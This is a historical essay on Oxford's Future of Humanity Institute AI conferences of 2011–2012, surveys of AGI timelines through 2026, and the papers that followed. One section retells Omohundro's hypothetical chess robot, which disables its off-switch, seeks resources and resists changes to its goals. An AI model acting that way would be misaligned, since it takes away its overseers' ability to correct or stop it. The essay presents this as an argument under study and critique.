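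The AGI conference group resembled the 2011 participants in its views on the consequences of machine intelligence. On average, the AGI group gave a 28% probability to an extremely good outcome and 24% to an existential catastrophe, but only 12% to a neutral outcome. The most-cited authors gave existential catastrophe 8%. Among the AGI participants, 46% chose brain emulation as an approach that might contribute most to HLMI, while none of the most-cited authors did. This suggests that the 8 votes for emulation in 2011 reflected the outlook of a particular community more than that of AI researchers in general.

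Müller and Bostrom also tried to find out whether sceptics were choosing not to respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, had refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. They pressed 28 other people who had not replied and got three answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected machine intelligence to arrive later, but three answers are too few to settle the question.

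### The forecasts in December 2026

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) argued the year after the poll that expert predictions of AI have a poor record, but later surveys have given dates close to the poll's 2050. In AI Impacts' list of these surveys, for example, the median year for an even chance of human-level AI was 2060 among 461 researchers in 2022 and 2047 among 1,714 in 2023.

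The same year, 2050, appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey from April and May 2026. The resemblance to 2011 is partly accidental, because the institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming they did so before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption only an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 comes to roughly 40%. The institute also used a demanding definition, under which the system had to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

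The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects advanced AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace its AI researchers with the world's best human team working without AI. This is a somewhat higher bar than the human-level AI researcher that one participant named as a milestone in 2011. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

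Such a system would easily meet the 2011 definition of HLMI. The median participant in 2011 gave HLMI only a 10% chance by 2028, and nobody chose an even-odds year before 2030. If Lifland and colleagues are right, every participant's even-odds year was too late.

Their forecasts have changed a good deal, however. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April the group had reversed direction, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The biggest reason for the November change was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3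 times was plausible, so the forecast depends heavily on an uncertain estimate.

There is also evidence that the more cautious panel underestimated how quickly AI was improving. In spring 2026, its median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

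Mathematics can be compared more directly with 2011, because one participant named AI mathematicians "as good as the best". According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it became clear from about mid-May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest mathematical problems. By August, The Irish Times' *A golden age of mathematics may be at hand* (2026) judged that AI had matched the best human mathematicians.

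In November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. The next day, the communities that develop Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct.

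Experts had not expected this so soon. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar award. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis was also the second of these problems to be solved in three months. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recalls that OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September.

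Whether this meets the participant's milestone depends on how one defines a mathematician. Alpöge guided Claude for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine*, who contrasts this with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett) reports on a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, who accept that AI can solve major problems but see that as only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. By their standard, much of the work remains to be done, because no one has yet understood the 17 million lines.

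If 2026 counts, the participant's rule implies HLMI by about 2031. But mathematics may be a poor guide to the rest of the 2011 definition. A computer can check a proof line by line, which lets an AI system practise on a vast number of problems and learn reliably from its mistakes. There is no comparable check for common sense or social skill. AI also reached this level in a way that few people at the conference seem to have had in mind. Many were watching for a machine as clever as a rat or a copy of a monkey's brain, whereas Claude learned mainly from human writing.

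## What followed, and how do the 2012 events relate to the 2011 conference?

FHI used the name Winter Intelligence again in December 2012, for two linked meetings at St Anne's College in Oxford. AGI-12 was the fifth in an annual series of conferences for people trying to build AGI, and the first held in Britain. AGI-Impacts was FHI's own meeting on the effects and risks of AGI. FHI called the pair the Winter Intelligence Multi-Conference in its announcement on PhilEvents, *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)*.

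Sandberg describes AGI-Impacts as a successor to the 2011 conference. At the time, FHI advertised it as the first conference on its subject, while the Oxford Martin School's event page, *Artificial General Intelligence*, lists it as the second part of AGI-12. These descriptions are compatible because FHI kept the name it had used in 2011, held a separate meeting on AI risk, and attached that meeting to a series that other people already ran.

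AGI-Impacts took place on 10 and 11 December. Sources differ on the dates of AGI-12. PhilEvents and Hobson's (2012) *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize* give 8–11 December, but Logic List's *AGI-12 / AGI-Impact* gives 7–11 December for the joint event. The schedule starts on the morning of Saturday the 8th, so the 7th may have been for arrivals. The main AGI-12 sessions filled the weekend. On Monday and Tuesday, AGI-12 held tutorials and a neuroscience session in the mornings, and AGI-Impacts followed in the afternoons.

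Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher at FHI, organised the academic side of AGI-Impacts, with support from Armstrong, Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh managed the practical side. PhilEvents lists no organisers for AGI-12, but Ben Goertzel, a leading figure in the AGI field, opened it.

### From open discussion to reviewed papers

It is unclear whether FHI invited the 2011 speakers individually. In its listing, FHI welcomed students as well as experts, so the audience, at least, was not limited to invited guests.

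For 2012, FHI issued a public call for papers, with abstracts of 400 to 800 words due by the end of August. It replaced the broad questions of 2011 with questions about how to predict the effects of superintelligent machines, which lines of research to avoid, and whether anyone could establish a rigorous study of ways to control AGI. The 2012 programme did not include group minds or the economics of IQ.

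The organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11 after double-blind review. The computer security expert Bruce Schneier and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro also gave keynote talks. Nine of these thirteen contributions became papers in a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, which Müller edited (*Risks of artificial general intelligence*, 2014). The call for papers covered impacts of every kind, but most authors wrote about risks, so Müller dropped "impacts" from the title.

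In his editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller says the AGI community initiated the link between the two meetings. He reports that the vast majority of the roughly 150 AGI-12 participants also attended AGI-Impacts, and he takes this as a sign of their openness to questions of safety. It probably was, but FHI had also made attendance easy, because the meetings shared a college and anyone registered for AGI-12 could attend AGI-Impacts free.

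Safety still seems to have been a minor subject for the builders themselves. Only two of the 38 contributed papers at AGI-12 have titles about safety or unintended behaviour, and Bill Hibbard, a retired computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote both. His "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors" won a $1,000 prize for the best paper at either meeting on how to develop safe designs or goals for AGI. The Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked, funded the prize. Hibbard compared his work to studying climate change. He told Hobson that he was not trying to create AI and expected IBM, Google or some other large organisation to do that.

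Some of the 2011 speakers also contributed to AGI-12 in 2012. Bostrom gave a keynote on controlling superintelligence, and Schmidhuber co-wrote one of the papers.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), Omohundro argued that military and economic competition was pushing engineers to build autonomous machines that act more or less rationally, and that such machines would be dangerous unless people designed them very carefully. He had published an earlier version of the argument in 2008.

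By a rational machine, Omohundro means one that maximises expected utility. Its designers give each possible outcome *o* a score *U*(*o*), and the machine chooses the action *a* with the highest average score, weighted by probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

His example, which he also gives in the post *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose score depends only on how many games of chess it wins against good players. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, but estimates a 10% chance that its owner will unplug it before it wins any. Its expected score is then 900. Disabling the switch would take the time of five games but remove that risk, raising the expected score to 995, so the robot disables it. Hurting the owner in the process wouldn't affect either figure, because only chess wins count toward the score.

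Like Bostrom's machine that calculates pi, the robot would try to acquire resources and protect its goal. It would have a reason to break into computers for processing power and rob banks to pay for chess tutors, and it would resist anyone who tried to make it value draughts as well. It might make copies of itself in several places as insurance. It would shift resources between its own parts until an extra unit of computing was equally useful in each one.

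Omohundro thinks machines would usually defend their goals, and he compares the chess robot to a paranoid sociopath. But he says a machine facing destruction might accept a change to its goals if it could keep some of the original ones, and one that had run out of money might agree to promote a company's products.

As a remedy, he proposes in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013) starting with limited systems that engineers can mathematically prove to be safe. People would use these to model human values and to prove the safety of somewhat more powerful successors, and so on. The strategy is named after the wooden frames that hold up a stone arch until it can support itself. He accepts that society would also have to detect dangerous systems built by others, which suggests "the need for pervasive surveillance", though he hopes that AI could limit this surveillance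 to precisely specified dangers.

A proof can establish only what someone has stated exactly, and "never harms people" is much harder to state exactly than "never uses more than this much memory." Omohundro leaves part of this problem to the early systems, but their designers would need a way to tell whether the systems had modelled human values correctly.

Omohundro reported in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* (2014) that the paper had become the journal's most downloaded ever, helped by a press release from the publisher. He noted that most of the news coverage focused on the dangers, and less of it on his proposals for safe development.

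### How well people had predicted AI

In the next paper in the issue, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) test Omohundro's earlier version of the argument. They divide it into a weak claim, that an AI of an ordinary design could develop these drives, and a strong claim, that it very probably would. They find good support for the weak claim, but the strong one needs further assumptions.

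One of these is about rationality. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that others can exploit an agent whose choices do not maximise some expected utility. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink, three pennies poorer. Omohundro expected machines to notice and remove such weaknesses. Armstrong and colleagues reply that people are inconsistent too, yet rarely lose much by it. A machine might also decide that becoming a strict maximiser was too risky, because it could permanently lose values it had failed to write into its utility function.

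Another problem for the strong claim is that many people don't want to improve themselves or acquire power. Anyone who expects nearly all advanced AIs to want these things has to explain why they would differ from people. Armstrong and colleagues still consider Omohundro's model useful, just as economists find supply and demand curves useful while knowing that real buyers are more complicated. A designer who thinks a particular AI would be safer than the chess robot can be asked to explain why.

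Armstrong and colleagues applied similar methods to four other famous predictions. One came from the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. The organisers thought that ten people could make significant progress in one summer on getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They were leading experts with a sensible plan, and Armstrong and colleagues argue that a careful reader in 1955 should have trusted them. Machines that do most of what the organisers listed arrived in the 2020s.

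Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who later refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey, had no background in AI when he attacked the field in 1965. He correctly foresaw that computers would struggle with ambiguity and context, and that the early optimism would fade. He was wrong to suggest that digital computers were already close to their limits.

John Searle's 1980 argument looks harder to test. He imagined himself in a room, following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language, and concluded that a computer running the same program would understand nothing either. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless derived three predictions from the intuitions behind the argument. They judged two correct, including the failure of AI programs that only manipulated labelled symbols. They thought it too early to judge the third, that a project using brain-like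 components would do better than one using ordinary computers. That prediction now looks wrong, since the leading AI systems run on ordinary digital chips, although their neural networks borrow loosely from the brain.

In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made detailed forecasts of the world in 2009. Armstrong and colleagues broke them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them, allowing two extra years for each to come true. Of the statements they assessed, the volunteers rated 27% true and 15% weakly true. Armstrong and colleagues thought the total of 42% was impressive for forecasts this specific, but they were less impressed by Kurzweil's own review, which counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct.

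They also examined Kurzweil's reasons by imagining that history had gone differently. He had proposed a general law that both evolution and technology accelerate. A few more meteor impacts or a worse plague could have greatly changed the timing of either, so the law is hard to believe. The steady growth of computing power is more robust, because it is hard to think of a small change to recent history that would have stopped it. Kurzweil's forecasts did fairly well because they relied mostly on that growth.

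Müller calls these results poor, especially for the optimists. Armstrong and colleagues judge some of the predictors less harshly in the paper. Their main criticisms are that all the predictors were too confident and that nobody could have known beforehand which ones to believe, since the Dartmouth experts failed where an outsider did well. They trust explicit models more than expert intuition, partly because experts develop good judgement through repeated tasks and quick feedback, which people who predict AGI don't get.

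They are most sceptical of predicted dates, but some of their evidence for this is doubtful. It comes from 95 dated forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala had already analysed in a 2012 paper. According to a note added to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), an error in the dataset affected that paper's findings. The five case studies do not depend on those data.

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish problems that steady work can solve from those that need a new idea, whose timing is much harder to predict. Their example of a problem needing a new idea is the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved when they wrote.

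### Machine ethics and the other papers

Some researchers hoped to make AI safe by giving it moral principles and the means to apply them, an approach known as machine ethics. Miles Brundage, who later worked at FHI, concluded in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) that this approach might make good behaviour more likely in some situations but could not guarantee it. Müller describes the limitations Brundage found as serious and deeply rooted in the nature of ethics.

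For example, a machine told always to be honest and never to cause distress needs a third principle for when the truth is distressing, and moral philosophers have not agreed on one. Telling it to choose whatever has the best consequences avoids this conflict, but the best choice is hard to calculate. With ten options at each of ten steps, the machine has ten billion plans to compare, even before it considers how other people might respond.

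Brundage treated these computational limits informally. Almost a decade later, *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) set out to analyse them with complexity theory, which classifies computational problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. It also noted that there were still no benchmarks for comparing the performance of ethical systems.

Many people behave decently even though they cannot compare ten billion plans either, so limits on calculation alone do not show that machine ethics is hopeless. Brundage's objection is strongest against anyone who wants a guarantee, such as the one Omohundro's scaffolding was meant to supply. Brundage added that even a technical solution to machine ethics would not be enough to ensure that intelligent systems had good effects on society.

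In the other six papers, Ted Goertzel wrote about the path from narrow to more general AI, Roman Yampolskiy about stopping machines from finding easy but useless ways to satisfy their goals, and Ben Goertzel about a design meant to keep its original goals while improving itself. Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov wrote about machines that learn values from more mature systems, András Kornai about whether a sufficiently rational machine would work out morality for itself, and Sandberg about whether brain emulations could suffer or have rights.

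### Müller's doubts

Müller was not sure that his contributors could do rigorous work yet. They were trying to identify and control the risks of machines whose form nobody knew, and with so little known, he feared that the work might look more like theology than science. Most of them assumed that a superintelligence would be an agent with goals, "rather like us", but he thought it might have no goals or individuality at all. He also wondered whether anything could have real goals without being able to feel pleasure and pain. If not, a machine with goals would deserve moral consideration, and controlling it would itself raise ethical problems.

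He replied that cautious progress is better than nothing. Earlier in the editorial he argues that even a small chance of human extinction justifies research, just as a 3% chance of a crash is enough to make a passenger get off a plane. The comparison supports taking the risk seriously, but getting off the plane certainly saves the passenger, whereas he worries that premature research might achieve nothing.

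The doubt was reasonable in 2014, when there was no general AI to experiment on. Researchers can now check some of Omohundro's claims by testing whether capable systems resist being switched off or pursue goals that nobody gave them, although today's systems may be a poor guide to much more powerful ones.

Müller republished the nine papers as a book, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and added two chapters. One is on long-term strategies for ending the existential risk from a rapid rise in AI's abilities. The other presents a more relaxed view of the singularity, a supposed point at which technological change becomes explosively fast.

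### FHI after the two conferences

By the time of AGI-Impacts, FHI had begun to hire people specifically to work on AI. Sandberg records that it took on Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong had already written for FHI in 2010, so he may only have changed roles. Sandberg's mailing-list post *Oxford* (2012) passed on an advertisement for another position, a three-year fellowship on machine superintelligence with a salary of £29,099 to £39,107. According to the advertisement, the fellow would study the long-term future of machine intelligence and its risks, and would not develop AI applications.

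The fellowship was part of the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which began in 2011 under Bostrom's direction and helped to organise AGI-Impacts. Müller came to FHI through this programme, and Sandberg gives him much of the credit for its AI conferences. The programme also supported work on the more immediate question of automation, in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of jobs might be at risk. Sandberg says people have often misunderstood this figure.

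In September 2013 FHI hosted a conference in Oxford on the philosophy and theory of AI. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett took part. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had circulated in manuscript at the 2011 conference, appeared in 2014 and became a bestseller. While he was writing it, a study group at FHI discussed the drafts and wrote its own research papers.

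FHI intended to continue the Winter Intelligence series but was too busy with new projects to hold a conference in winter 2013, according to a reply from FHI that a reader posted under *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*. It expected to keep to two-year intervals, though this was not "set in stone". The next conference would then have been around the end of 2014, but there is no sign that it took place. In his account of FHI's AI conferences, Sandberg goes from the 2013 meeting to two held by the Future of Life Institute, a separate organisation, in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in California in 2017. FHI took part in both.

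FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from raising funds or hiring since 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.
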